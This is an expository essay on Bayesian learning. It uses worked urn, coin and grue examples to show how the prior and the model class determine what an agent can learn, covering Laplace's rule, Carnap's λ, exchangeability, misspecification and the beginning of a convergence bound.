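# Bayesian learning about an unknown environment: how the prior and the model class decide what can be learned

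## How a Bayesian agent turns a prior into predictions

Bayesian learning is a procedure for predicting an unknown process. The learner starts with a set of candidate descriptions of the process and a weight for each. It predicts each observation by taking a weighted average of the candidates' predictions, then shifts weight towards the candidates that gave the actual observation a higher probability. The rule for shifting the weight is a theorem of probability that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century. Statisticians use this procedure to estimate quantities from data, and many philosophers treat it as a standard for rational belief.

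Bayes' rule does not settle which candidates an agent should start with or how it should first weight them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes an "establishment view" among Bayesians, going back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, the founders of subjective probability. On this view, a rational agent must have coherent degrees of belief and update them by Bayes' rule, but it may choose its starting point freely. Any starting point will then suit some circumstances and fail in others, and in small cases simple arithmetic is enough to find out which.

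The *environment* is the process that produces the agent's observations, in some cases in response to its actions. A *model*, or hypothesis, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything observed so far. The *model class* is the set of models to which the agent gives any weight. The *prior* is the agent's probability distribution before it sees the data. It assigns weights to the models and, through them, probabilities to whole sequences of observations. A model's *likelihood* is the probability it assigned to the observed data. The *posterior* is the set of weights on the models after taking the data into account. The *predictive distribution*, or mixture, is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by the current posterior.

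Bayes' rule connects these. If $w(M)$ is the weight on model $M$, and $P_M(x)$ and $P_{\text{mix}}(x)$ are the probabilities that the model and the mixture gave to the observation $x$ that in fact came, then

$$w_{\text{new}}(M) = w_{\text{old}}(M) \times \frac{P_M(x)}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}.$$

A model's weight doubles if it gave the event twice the mixture's probability, and halves if it gave the event half that probability. The weights still add up to 1, because the mixture's probability is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Only relative performance matters, so a model can gain weight while predicting badly if the other models predict worse.

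### Three beliefs about one urn

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* (2007) has an example small enough to work through completely. An urn holds ten balls, each red or white, and an agent draws them one at a time without putting any back. The agent did not see anyone fill the urn, but it may have a belief about how that happened. Here are three such beliefs:

- *Five and five*: somebody put in exactly five red balls and five white ones.
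- *Unknown chance*: somebody picked a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then made each ball red with that chance.
- *Fair coin*: somebody tossed a fair coin for each ball and put in a red one for heads.

(In *Inductive Bias* the coin is a monkey that picks red with chance 1/4. A chance of 1/2 makes all three beliefs agree about the first ball.)

| Belief | First ball red | Next ball red, after one red | Next ball red, after three reds |
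|---|---|---|---|
| Five and five | 1/2 | 4/9 | 2/7 |
| Unknown chance | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After one red draw, the five-and-five agent knows that four of the remaining nine balls are red, and each further red makes the next one less likely. The fair-coin agent keeps predicting red with probability 1/2, because the tosses were independent and one ball carries no information about another. After three reds it knows that at least three of the ten balls were red, but this doesn't help it predict the next draw. The monkey's urn should rarely begin with three reds, but when it does, its observer still gives a fourth red a probability of exactly 1/4. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, write that assuming observations are independent expresses "no learning".

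The unknown-chance agent expects the trend to continue, and after one red draw it gives a second red a probability of 2/3. If every chance is equally likely, then so is every number of red balls from 0 to 10. An urn with $x$ reds yields a red first draw with probability $x/10$, so after a red draw Bayes' rule gives that urn a weight proportional to $x$, which is $x/55$. Such an urn yields a second red with probability $(x-1)/9$, and the weighted average is $330/495 = 2/3$. Paterson and Stinson (2024), in *Daniel Litt's Probability Puzzle*, do this calculation for an urn of 100 balls and show that the answer is 2/3 for any urn of at least two balls. They also identify a tempting mistake, which is to forget to reweight and treat every urn with at least one red ball as equally likely after the draw, giving an answer of 1/2.

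The mathematician Daniel Litt posted the 100-ball version on social media in January 2024, and only about 22% of the tens of thousands who voted chose correctly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Perplexing the Web, One Probability Puzzle at a Time*. One respondent, George Lowther, found an argument with almost no arithmetic. For the ten-ball version, we line up eleven balls, discard one at random, and colour everything to its left white and everything to its right red. The first draw was red, so it came from the right of the gap. The next ball is equally likely to lie to the left of the gap, between the gap and the first draw, or to the right of the first draw, and it is red in the last two cases.

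Litt remarked that by changing how the urn is filled one can make red more likely, green more likely, or neither. Marchand, in *On an intriguing urn probability problem*, has a formula that shows what does the work. If an urn holds $M$ balls, and the agent's distribution for the number of reds $N$ has mean $E$ and variance $V$, then

$$P(\text{second red} \mid \text{first red}) = \frac{1}{M-1}\left(\frac{V}{E} + E - 1\right).$$

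With ten balls, all three beliefs have mean 5. The variance is 0 for five and five, which gives 4/9 in the formula, 10 for the unknown chance, which gives 2/3, and 2.5 for the fair coin, which gives 1/2. So whether a red ball raises or lowers the probability of another red depends on how unsure the agent is about the urn's contents. When balls are drawn without replacement, a variance of exactly 2.5 makes the information from a red ball cancel the effect of removing it. If the agent puts the first ball back, Marchand's version of the formula gives 0.55 under the fair coin, and the five-and-five agent is the one whose prediction never changes.

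All three agents would say "one half" if someone asked them about the first ball, or about the fourth ball before any draw. Yet they respond to the same red ball in three different ways, so the number 1/2 cannot be what distinguishes them and cannot be the prior. The difference shows up in the probabilities of sequences. For two draws:

| Belief | Red, red | Red, white | White, red | White, white |
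|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five and five | 2/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 2/9 |
| Unknown chance | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In every row, the probabilities of the two sequences that begin with red add up to 1/2. The agent's prediction after drawing a red ball depends on how that 1/2 is divided between them, which the total alone doesn't show.

The fair-coin prior in the last row gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten draws the same probability, so an agent that uses it learns nothing. The unknown-chance prior is uniform over the number of red balls instead, and an agent that uses it learns quickly. Either prior could be taken as a description of ignorance. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent can learn only if its prior gives some sequences more probability than others, and that an agent whose prior favours sequences that do not occur can do worse than one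 that gives all sequences equal probability.

### Why a prediction rule and a prior are the same object

The two-draw table came from the prediction rules by multiplication. The probability of two reds under the unknown-chance belief is the probability of a first red, 1/2, times the probability of a second red given the first, 2/3. This is the chain rule of probability, and it works for a sequence of any length:

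$$P(\text{whole sequence}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid h_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $h_t$ is the list of everything observed before it (empty at the first step), and the sign $\prod$ means that the $n$ probabilities are multiplied together.

A rule for predicting the next ball therefore determines the probability of every sequence. Conversely, the prediction for the next ball can be found by dividing one sequence probability by another. For example, the unknown-chance agent assigns probability 1/12 to white, white, red and 1/3 to white, white, so its probability of red after two whites is (1/12)/(1/3) = 1/4. The agent's usual formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the same answer. Under this rule, the next ball is red with probability $(R+1)/(n+2)$ after $R$ reds in $n$ draws.

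The same equivalence holds for infinite sequences, by a theorem of Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea. Under mild technical conditions, one can freely choose the distribution of the first observation, then that of the second given the first, and so on, and exactly one distribution over whole sequences fits those choices. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, conclude that picking a prior over models and picking a prediction strategy are "equivalent routes". The one small exception is that a prior gives no prediction after a sequence of probability zero, such as six reds under the five-and-five prior, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

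The prior, taken as a distribution over sequences, therefore never changes. It already determines the agent's predictions after every possible history. To update, the agent removes the sequences that conflict with what has happened and rescales the probabilities of the rest. "Updating a prior" usually refers to changing the weights on models or the probability of the next event.

Almost any prediction rule defines a prior, so a rule that looks reasonable can correspond to a very odd one. *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting whatever frequencies you have observed. After one red ball, this rule predicts with probability 1 that the next ball will be red, and so on for every ball after it, so its prior is certain that all observations are equal. Blending in a little of a fixed starting distribution fixes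 this, and with two colours one such blend is Laplace's rule. After $n$ draws the two rules' predictions differ by at most $1/(n+2)$ on the same data, yet the first rule's prior excludes every sequence that contains both colours, while Laplace's excludes no finite sequence. Dreassi and colleagues object when statisticians call observed frequencies a predictive distribution and then treat them as an agent's beliefs, but not when they use them as an *estimate* of an unknown distribution.

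The urn has definite contents, and perhaps nobody tossed a coin or picked a chance to determine them. Fortini and Petrone insist that a Bayesian predictive distribution is a rule for learning from information and need not describe the physical mechanism behind the data. On that reading, the calculations so far are beyond dispute, but they do not determine which belief about the urn to hold.

### Mixing the three beliefs

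Suppose the agent cannot decide among the three stories, so it includes each as a model in its model class with a weight of 1/3. The first ball is red. All three models gave that a probability of 1/2, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 for each of them and the weights stay at 1/3. The agent's probability that the next ball is red still rises from 1/2 to 29/54 (about 0.54), because the models' predictions for the second ball are now 4/9, 2/3 and 1/2. If the second ball is also red, the weights become 8/29, 12/29 and 9/29.

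The differences between the models are much clearer after five reds in a row. By the chain rule, the five-and-five model assigns this sequence probability $\frac{5}{10}\cdot\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{2}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{252}$, the unknown-chance model assigns it $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{5}{6} = \frac{1}{6}$, and the fair-coin model assigns it $\frac{1}{32}$.

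| Model | Probability of five reds | Weight after five reds | Next ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five and five | 1/252 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Unknown chance | 1/6 | 0.83 | 6/7 |
| Fair coin | 1/32 | 0.15 | 1/2 |
| Mixture | 0.067 | | 0.785 |

Two methods give the 0.785. The first averages the models' next predictions using the posterior weights. The second divides the mixture's probability for six reds by its probability for five, which doesn't require computing a posterior. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes both methods for a general mixture.

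The division into models is partly a choice of description. The unknown-chance model is a mixture of infinitely many coins with different biases, and the fair coin is one of them. An agent that described its beliefs as a single mixture of these coins, with extra weight on the fair one, would make identical predictions. The averaging inside the unknown-chance model also explains why its probability of red is only 6/7 after five reds in five draws. The single bias that best fits those draws is a chance of 1. Fortini and Petrone say standard non-Bayesian prediction would plug in that best estimate, which makes the forecaster certain of red.

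### Log loss, regret and KL divergence

The usual score for comparing predictors here is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 for the actual outcome gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Log loss suits Bayesian prediction because the probability of a sequence is, by the chain rule, the product of the probabilities given to each successive outcome, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The total loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. For five reds, the loss is 7.98 bits for the five-and-five model, 5 bits for the fair coin, 2.58 bits for the unknown-chance model and 3.89 bits for the mixture.

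A predictor's *regret* against another is its cumulative loss minus the other's on the same data. After five reds, the mixture's regret is 1.31 bits against the unknown-chance model and minus 1.11 bits against the fair coin. Whatever the draws, its regret against any of the three models never exceeds $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, because the mixture always gives a sequence at least a third of the probability that the model gives it.

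*KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Suppose the unknown-chance story is true and the first ball was red. The right probability for a second red is then 2/3, but a fair-coin agent uses 1/2. If the second ball is red, the agent's log loss is 0.415 bits higher than it would have been with the right probability, and if the ball is white, it is 0.585 bits lower. The average extra loss, $\frac{2}{3}(0.415) - \frac{1}{3}(0.585)$, is about 0.08 bits. The wrong distribution can have the lower loss on a single draw, but the average extra loss is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

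### When the truth is in the model class, and when it is not

A learning problem is *realizable* when the true environment is in the model class. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, works in this setting. The agent doesn't know the true distribution, but it knows a class that contains it and predicts with a mixture over that class. The three-model agent's problem is realizable if somebody filled the urn in one of the three ways. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, starts from the harder setting, where any process may generate the sequence and the class is only a pool of predictors for comparison. One can still ask how much regret the agent has against the best predictor in the pool, even if none of them is right.

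A prior has a *grain of truth* when it gives the true environment positive weight, however small. Suppose a fourth story, that all ten balls are red, is the true one. An agent that gave it a weight of 0.01, and 0.33 to each of the others, raises it to 0.13 after five reds and to 0.25 after ten. An agent that gave it zero keeps it at zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the old weight, even though the all-red model would have predicted every draw perfectly. With a continuous range of models, a prior can cover the truth and still have no grain of truth. If the agent spreads its weight evenly over all chances between 0 and 1, every interval has positive weight but no single chance does, including 1/2.

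A model's weight can also fall to zero during learning. The five-and-five model gives no probability to the sixth ball being red, so if it is red, the model permanently loses all its weight. Sterkenburg notes that a predictor in this situation drops out of the mixture. The remaining weights are about 0.90 on the unknown chance and 0.10 on the fair coin.

A model class or prior is *misspecified* when it leaves out the true environment. This can happen even to an agent that is right about the contents of the urn. Paterson and Stinson point out the puzzle's unstated assumption that every ball is equally likely to be drawn, when whoever filled the urn might have put one colour near the top. Suppose the urn holds five reds on top of five whites and the agent draws from the top. Over ten draws the mixture loses 9.1 bits, while a model that included the layers would lose none. The five-and-five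 model ends with about three quarters of the weight, which is reasonable as an estimate of what was in the urn, but that model predicted the order of the draws poorly. No choice of positive weights on the three models would have helped much, because all of them are *exchangeable*, meaning that they give the same probability to any reordering of the same balls.

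## Worked calculations: what different model classes can and cannot see

The three beliefs about the urn differed in almost every respect, but all of them were exchangeable. Exchangeability is often the right assumption, but it also determines which regularities an agent can learn from its data. For coin flips, we can work out by hand which ones it misses.

### Judging order to be irrelevant

Suppose an agent is about to watch four flips of a coin. If its prior is exchangeable, it assigns the same probability to each of HHHT, HHTH, HTHH and THHH. The agent can choose the total probability of these four sequences.

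W. E. Johnson stated this condition in 1924 as a "permutation postulate", and de Finetti gave the classic treatment of it in *La prévision* (1937). Rudolf Carnap required it in his logic of induction and called it symmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap had read Johnson's version, taken notes on it and forgotten it.

De Finetti's theorem shows what an agent's prior must look like if it accepts exchangeability. There are $\binom{n}{r}$ sequences of $n$ flips with $r$ heads, and exchangeability makes them equally probable. The same is true of the possible color sequences when someone empties an urn of $n$ balls, $r$ of them red, by drawing one ball at a time at random. The agent's prior is therefore identical to the prior of someone who thinks the urn came from a row of urns with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n$ red balls, with some probability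 for each. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, calls this result, which assumes only exchangeability, the finite representation theorem.

If the agent makes the same judgement about every number of flips, however large, the urns grow without limit. Drawing a few balls from an enormous urn is practically the same as flipping a coin with a fixed bias, and in the limit the probability of a sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ flips is

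$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\mu(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the coin's chance of heads and $\mu$ is a distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. An agent that has only ever judged order to be irrelevant thus predicts exactly as if the coin had a fixed bias that it did not know.

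Some philosophers conclude that talk of an unknown chance really describes one's own exchangeable beliefs. Schwarz questions their premise because he doesn't think rational degrees of belief should be exchangeable. Carnap asked for exchangeability only in initial beliefs that contain no information about the individual cases, and accepted that someone who had learned more could rationally give it up.

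The finite theorem covers more priors than the infinite one. The five-and-five belief is exchangeable over its ten draws, but each red ball drawn lowers the probability that the next is red, which cannot happen under any mixture of coins. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, a head never lowers the probability that the next toss is a head. It need not raise it either, because certainty that the coin is fair is also an exchangeable prior, and under it no tosses change the probability of the next head. Pettigrew (2022) concludes in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively* that we must accept this prior as rational, however little we like the consequences.

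### Laplace's rule and Carnap's λ

The unknown-chance belief is the mixture in which $\mu$ is uniform. It makes every number of heads from 0 to $n$ equally likely, so each number gets $1/(n+1)$, and the orders within a group share that equally:

$$P(\text{a given sequence with } h \text{ heads}) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}}.$$

The probability that the next toss is a head is the probability of the sequence with one more head divided by the probability of the sequence so far. This equals $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell reports that Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier got the same formula in 1799 for an urn without replacement, whatever the number of balls in it, and that the historian Isaac Todhunter found the agreement remarkable. The theorem explains the agreement, because both set-ups are exchangeable and make every count equally likely, and those two facts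 fix the probability of every sequence.

John Maynard Keynes thought that the rule contradicted itself. As *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) presents his argument, the derivation starts with an unknown probability of heads, with all values equally likely, and ends with a probability of 1/2 before any flips. But the 1/2 is the average over the possible biases, and people can agree on that average while disagreeing about the distribution behind it, as the urn agents did. In the finite version, the unknown quantity is just the share of red balls, so there isn't even an apparent "probability of a probability".

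Carnap put Laplace's rule into a family. If there are $k$ possible outcomes and outcome $i$ has come up $n_i$ times in $n$ trials, then

$$P(\text{next is } i) = \frac{n_i + \lambda/k}{n + \lambda}.$$

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency $n_i/n$, with weight $n/(n+\lambda)$, and the starting value $1/k$, with weight $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$. The agent behaves as though it had already seen $\lambda$ trials, divided evenly among the outcomes. For a coin, setting $\lambda = 2$ gives Laplace's rule.

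| λ | Next head, after ten heads in ten flips | Heads in a row needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.545 | 400 |

λ sets the speed of learning, so an agent with fifty times the λ needs fifty times as many heads to reach the same confidence. If the frequency of heads converges, the predictions for all positive values of λ converge to the same value. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent uses the observed frequency as its prediction, so if it has seen only a single head, it is certain that every later toss will be heads.

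Huttegger (2016) gives a slightly wider family, with a separate number $\alpha_i$ for each outcome in place of $\lambda/k$. The $\alpha_i$ may all be negative as long as the sequence is finite. With $\alpha = -5$ for each colour, the probability that the next ball is red is $(1-5)/(1-10) = 4/9$ after one red ball and $(3-5)/(3-10) = 2/7$ after three, the same as the five-and-five agent's predictions.

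A faster learner isn't always a better one. On ten heads, the $\lambda = 2$ agent loses 3.5 bits and the slower $\lambda = 100$ agent loses 9.4. On any sequence of five heads and five tails, the $\lambda = 2$ agent loses 11.4 bits and the $\lambda = 100$ agent loses 10.1. Carnap made the general point that for any two inductive methods, there is some possible world in which the first does better. *Inductive Logic* describes him as treating λ in 1952 rather like a choice of car, to be replaced if it gave poor service, and later preferring a more principled choice.

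*Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) considers one such principle, that we should adopt a method only if it is at least as accurate as every rival by its own estimates. Under certain assumptions, exactly one value of λ meets this condition. Sometimes that value is zero, which nobody should adopt, and the paper takes this as a reason to reconsider the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy.

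The formula also needs $k$, so the agent must have a complete list of possible outcomes before it starts. An agent that lists only two colours, neither of them green, assigns no probability to drawing a green ball. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, says that exchangeable sequences are the right tool when the outcomes are known in advance, and exchangeable random partitions are the right tool when they are not.

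### Patterns that a count leaves out

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He put the start of recorded history five thousand years back, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. The prior behind his rule gives much lower probability to long runs of future sunrises. After $n$ successes, the probability that the first $N$ trials all succeed is $(n+1)/(N+1)$, so the chance that the sun also rises on each of the next 1,826,213 days is only about 1/2. This probability goes to zero as $N$ grows, so under this prior no number of sunrises gives any support to the claim that the sun will always rise.

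The reason is that a uniform prior over biases gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 1, so it lacks the grain of truth discussed in the urn examples. Every positive λ has the same defect, which *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996) describes as a common criticism of Carnap's family from the outset. J. B. S. Haldane proposed a repair in 1932. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, by Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, explains that his rule gives the universal generalisation a positive probability. Suppose an agent puts half its weight on "always heads" and half on the unknown bias with a uniform prior. Ten heads in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/11 under the second, so seeing them raises the probability of "always heads" to 11/12. The agent then gives the next head a probability of 0.993, compared with 0.917 under the uniform prior alone.

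"Always heads" is an extreme bias, but some regularities are not biases at all, such as strict alternation (HTHTHT...). After an even number of flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. After an odd number, there is one more head than tails, so the agent leans slightly towards heads, and the next flip is tails. This continues however many flips the agent sees. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, uses this "switchy" pattern as an objection to exchangeable priors generally. An agent with such a prior uses only the counts, so it treats ten heads and ten tails in alternation as the same evidence as ten heads followed by ten tails.

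For an alternating coin, 1/2 is at least the best fixed bias, and theorems on misspecified priors explain when a posterior settles on the nearest available model in this way. Some sequences have no best fixed bias. One example is a coin that gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. At the end of every block of heads, Laplace's rule gives another head a probability of exactly 2/3. At the end of the blocks of 2, 8 and 32 tails, it gives another tail probabilities of 0.600, 0.647 and 0.662. Each time, the rule favors the side that is about to be absent for the whole next block.

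The block of 64 heads begins after 21 heads and 42 tails, so the agent gives the first of the 64 a probability of 22/65, or 0.34. Its probability of heads returns to 1/2 only after 21 more heads. By the end of the block that probability has risen to 2/3, but the next 128 outcomes are tails. Because the frequency of heads never settles, the posterior doesn't settle on any bias, and the stretches of wrong predictions get longer as the sequence continues.

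Over the first 127 flips, this agent's total log loss is still lower than that of a fair-coin model (119.6 bits compared with 127), because for most of each long block it gives the correct outcome a probability above 1/2. But almost any agent that could represent the runs would do far better.

### Adding the missing model

The agent can learn the alternating pattern if it has a second model. In this model, the first flip is heads with probability 1/2, and each later flip repeats the one before with the same unknown probability, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. This is Laplace's rule again, applied to "same as last time" and "different from last time" instead of heads and tails.

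Twenty alternating flips contain ten heads. The old model gives that sequence a probability of

$$\frac{1}{21 \times \binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1}{21 \times 184{,}756} = \frac{1}{3{,}879{,}876}.$$

Under the new model, the first flip has probability $\frac{1}{2}$ and the nineteen changes in a row that follow have probability $\frac{1}{20}$, so the whole sequence has probability $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{40}$. The data favour the new model by a factor of about 97,000. An agent that gave it a prior weight of 1/1000 starts with odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by that factor gives odds of about 97 to 1, or a posterior weight of 0.99.

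| Prior weight on the new model | After 10 flips | After 20 flips | After 30 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prior is a thousand times smaller, the agent needs about ten more flips to reach the same odds, since by this stage each flip nearly doubles them. If the prior is zero, the posterior stays at zero however many flips the agent sees.

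The new model also does better on the doubling blocks, although nobody designed it for them. The coin changes sides only six times in the first 127 flips, and the new model loses 40.2 bits on them where the old one loses 119.6. It learns that the coin is streaky but not that the blocks double, so at the end of the 64 heads it still assigns probability 0.945 to another head. Predicting the change requires a third model that includes the doubling. Neth points to work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman on weaker forms of exchangeability that capture some order-dependent patterns, and warns that things get complicated quickly.

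An agent may also suspect that its class is wrong without being able to name what is missing. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, imagines a student who has to choose a prior for irregular coins made of an unfamiliar material. The student can't say what to expect, but would be surprised by twelve strictly alternating flips or by eight heads in a row. The uniform prior over biases doesn't match those reactions, because it gives the alternating sequence a probability of 1/12,012 but the eight heads 1/9, which is too high to be much of a surprise. Lopez-Wild proposes starting from such a list of surprising sequences and looking for priors that agree with it.

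### Three ways to miss a feature

An agent that keeps predicting 1/2 on an alternating coin may have no model of alternation, or it may have one with a prior of one in a million. After twenty flips, the first agent gives the next change a probability of exactly 0.5 and the second gives it 0.54, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart. After thirty flips the difference is plain, because the second agent has found the pattern, which the first can never do. An experimenter who watches a person overlook a feature faces the same ambiguity.

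An agent can also get a feature wrong when its model class is complete and its prior is generous. Suppose a lamp lights when certain objects are put on a box, and the agent has two models of which objects work. In one, cubes light the lamp, and in the other, red objects do, each with a 5% chance of the opposite result. The agent gives the shape model a prior probability of 0.7 and the colour model 0.3. It then sees a long run of objects, all either red cubes, which usually light the lamp, or blue balls, which usually don't.

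Both models give each of these observations the same probability, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is always 1 and the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 however many objects are observed. Sober's *No Model, No Inference* makes the point more generally: when two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, any difference in their posterior probabilities comes from the prior.

The shape and colour hypotheses make different predictions for the first blue cube. The agent predicts that the lamp will light with probability $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$. If it stays dark, the weights become proportional to $0.7 \times 0.05$ and $0.3 \times 0.95$, so shape falls to 0.11 and colour rises to 0.89. A second blue cube with the same result takes colour above 0.99. Together, the two cubes change the weights more than the ten thousand uninformative objects did.

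| What is wrong | More data of the same kind | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is missing from the class | No effect on its weight, which stays at zero | A new model |
| The feature has a tiny prior | The weight rises, after a delay | Patience, or a larger prior |
| Two features always coincide | The odds stay at the prior odds | An object that has one feature without the other |

The two failures also differ in how easily they can be detected. On the alternating coin, the log loss of the agent without the right model stays at about one bit per flip, and someone looking at its record could notice that a simple rule would have predicted every flip. The shape-and-colour agent predicts as well as anyone could until the blue cube appears, so nobody could tell from its log loss before then that it might be wrong about what lights the lamp.

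These calculations are exact, and each proves that a certain failure is possible for a specific prior and sequence. They can't show how often the failure happens, because that depends on which sequences agents actually meet, and the alternating coin and the doubling blocks are in the literature because exchangeable priors do badly on them. One could calculate the average damage over a probability distribution on environments, but the answer would depend on that distribution, which is another prior. Estimating how often these failures happen requires data on actual environments and learners.

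### Grue, or why the choice of predicates is a choice of prior

In the lamp example, finding a blue cube would settle which hypothesis was right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a case in which no observation can do this yet. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not observed before then. *Bleen* swaps green and blue in this definition. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both predicted these observations with certainty, but they disagree about any emerald first observed after that time.

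Laplace's rule gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Suppose an emerald is grue if it is green and among the first ten observed, or blue and observed later, and suppose the first ten are all green. An agent that counts green emeralds gives the eleventh a probability of 11/12 of being green, while an agent that counts grue emeralds gives it the same probability of being grue, and therefore blue. Both agents gave the first ten observations a probability of 1/11, so those observations don't favor either agent.

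Neth works through the smallest version, with two emeralds and "grue" switching from green to blue after the first. Making each possible number of green emeralds equally likely gives green-green and blue-blue probability 1/3 each and the two mixed sequences 1/6 each, as in the unknown-chance row of the urn's two-draw table. Making each possible number of grue emeralds equally likely instead gives the mixed sequences 1/3 each and the other two 1/6 each. Seeing a green first emerald then raises the probability of a green second one from 1/2 to 2/3 for an agent with the first prior, and lowers it to 1/3 for an agent with the second. The priors differ because the agents applied the same rule, "be neutral about how many", to different predicates.

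Goodman argued that whether the definition of a predicate like "grue" mentions a time depends on which predicates one starts with. Somebody who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if observed before the change, bleen if not". In the coin example, the agent could learn the alternating sequence once its model replaced heads and tails with same and different. An agent does even better if it counts flips that are "heads on an odd turn or tails on an even turn", a predicate with the same structure as grue. It then gives the twenty alternating flips probability 1/21. Ruling out predicates because their definitions mention a time would keep this agent from learning a very simple pattern.

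Neth's reply in *Random Emeralds* depends on how we obtain the emeralds. If we sample at random, and the colour of an emerald carries no information about when we will observe it, then our prior must be exchangeable with respect to green, meaning that all orders of the same number of green and blue emeralds are equally probable. This limits the prior of "all grue", which requires all the green emeralds to come before all the blue ones. With ten emeralds and a change after the fifth, there are 252 orders of five green and five blue, so the hypothesis can't have a prior above 1/252. With fifty emeralds and the change still after the fifth, the limit is 1/2,118,760. Exchangeability doesn't limit the prior of "all green", because fifty green emeralds have only one possible colour order.

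Neth argues that random sampling doesn't justify a prior that is exchangeable with respect to grue. This answers the objection that a grue-speaker can run the argument backwards, since under such a prior "all green" is the hypothesis that needs a special order, with all the grue emeralds first and the bleen ones after. An agent that will sample two emeralds at random could reasonably give probability 0.6 to both being blue and 0.4 to both being green. But both green means grue then bleen, and both blue means bleen then grue, so exchangeability for grue would force the two probabilities to be equal. For this agent, learning that a particular emerald is grue is also evidence about when it is sampled, because it makes it 60% likely that the emerald comes second, whereas learning that it is green leaves that probability at 50%.

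This breaks the symmetry without appealing to which language is more natural, but it raises the question of why we believe that colour is independent of observation. A grue-speaker can say that colour does depend on when we look, and Neth replies only that this is like believing in magic. He leaves open what grounds our belief in independence, and allows that perhaps nothing does.

Sober argues more bluntly that we favour green because we hold substantive theories, for example that emeralds share a microstructure which fixes their colour, and that without some such assumption we can infer nothing about the next emerald. He imagines an urn of a thousand balls, filled at random from a source that is half red and half green, and says that after 250 green draws in a row the probability of green on the next draw would still be 0.5. That is right if the balls stay out of the urn. But Sober has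 them put back, so the draws are evidence about what the urn holds, and the probability rises to about 0.60. His main point survives the mistake, since the answer still depends on what we assume about how the urn was filled.

Others accept that the choice is open. Carnap treated it as a practical question about which language to adopt before doing any inductive logic. Subjective Bayesianism holds that coherence is the only constraint on a prior. Avni considers it a drawback of this view that it arguably has to let a rational agent conclude from many green emeralds that all emeralds are grue. Moreland, in *On Projecting Grue*, argues that nobody can dismiss such predicates in advance, and that the question is always in what way a given sample is random.

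Neth's own examples support Moreland on this. If green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and so lie closer to the surface, a miner digs up the green ones first. The order of observation then carries information, so the prior should not be exchangeable. A long run of green gives the miner little reason to expect the deeper emeralds to be green too.

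## Convergence theorems: when the evidence corrects the prior

An agent that gave the "same or different" model a prior weight of 1/1000 found the alternating pattern within about twenty flips. Convergence theorems give general conditions on a prior under which data will correct it in this way. The simplest also quantifies the loss incurred during the correction.

### What a low prior weight costs

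This theorem needs no assumption about where the data come from. Let $M$ be a model with prior weight $w(M)$, and let $x$ be any finite sequence of observations. The mixture's probability for $x$ is a weighted sum over all the models, and $M$ alone contributes $w(M)P_M(x)$ to it. No other term is negative, so

$$P_{\text{mix}}(x) \ge w(M)\,P_M(x).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

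$$-\log P_{\text{mix}}(x) \le -\log P_M(x) - \log w(M).$$

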